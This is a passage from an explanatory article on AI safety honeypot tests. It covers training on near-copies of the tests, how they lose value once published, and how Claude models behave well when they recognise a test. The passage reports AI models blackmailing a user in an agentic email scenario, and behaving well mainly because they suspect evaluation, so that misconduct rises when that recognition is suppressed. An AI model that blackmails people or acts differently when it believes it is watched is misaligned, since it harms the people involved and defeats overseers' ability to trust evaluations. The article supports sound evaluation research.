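However, training on the near-copies did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated audits, in which another AI probes a model in many simulated conversations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can remove the warning sign without substantially reducing the underlying problem.

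The researchers had much more success with training data that looked nothing like the tests. In their "difficult advice" data, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for help, and the AI only gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this data did as well on the honeypots as one trained on about 85 million tokens of near-copies. It also did best on an older version of the automated audit. But dissimilarity from the tests was not enough by itself. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

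Another experiment trained a model on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. If the blackmail had been only an accident of one finely tuned prompt, general ethical training would probably not have reduced it so much. Kutasov and colleagues instead attribute the blackmail to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included almost no agents with tools.

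The model trained on near-copies is overfitted to honeypots only in the broad sense, since it also did better on honeypots that were not in its training data. Once developers have designed training data in response to a particular test, a good score on that test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, whether or not the model is called overfitted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 only partly fits this pattern. Anthropic also found large improvements over earlier models on its automated audits, so the gains were not limited to honeypots, although other changes in training may explain them. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on honeypots.

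Publishing a test can also spoil it, because models trained on internet text may have descriptions of the blackmail scenario in their training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pre-training had ended before Anthropic published the scenario, which is no longer possible with new models.

### Good behaviour that depends on spotting the test

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. On a set of 100 honeypot prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed directions in the model's internal activations that seemed to represent ideas such as "fictional" or "test". Most of the directions that had any effect raised the rate of misconduct to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misconduct, so disturbing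 the activations probably doesn't explain the increase by itself.

The 8 or 9% is the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts, so chance may have inflated it. Even so, it is below the 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 without interference. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain some of the good behaviour, though perhaps not most of it.

Anthropic published another study of the question in July 2026. According to the Russian news site The Insider, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never blackmailed anyone in the email scenario, but internal patterns for "fake" and "invented" became active before it answered. When the researchers switched those patterns off, in some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair.

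A model that behaves well whenever a situation looks staged will also pass new honeypots that look staged, so writing more of them would not expose this problem.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the honeypot-like training and other material that it suspected of teaching the model to recognise tests. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that suppressing this recognition now increased blackmail only slightly and did not change the results of the other two honeypots. But by the end of training, the model mentioned that it might be in a test about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Because the honeypots prompt such remarks so strongly, Anthropic no longer relies on them as its main evidence about the risk they were designed to measure.
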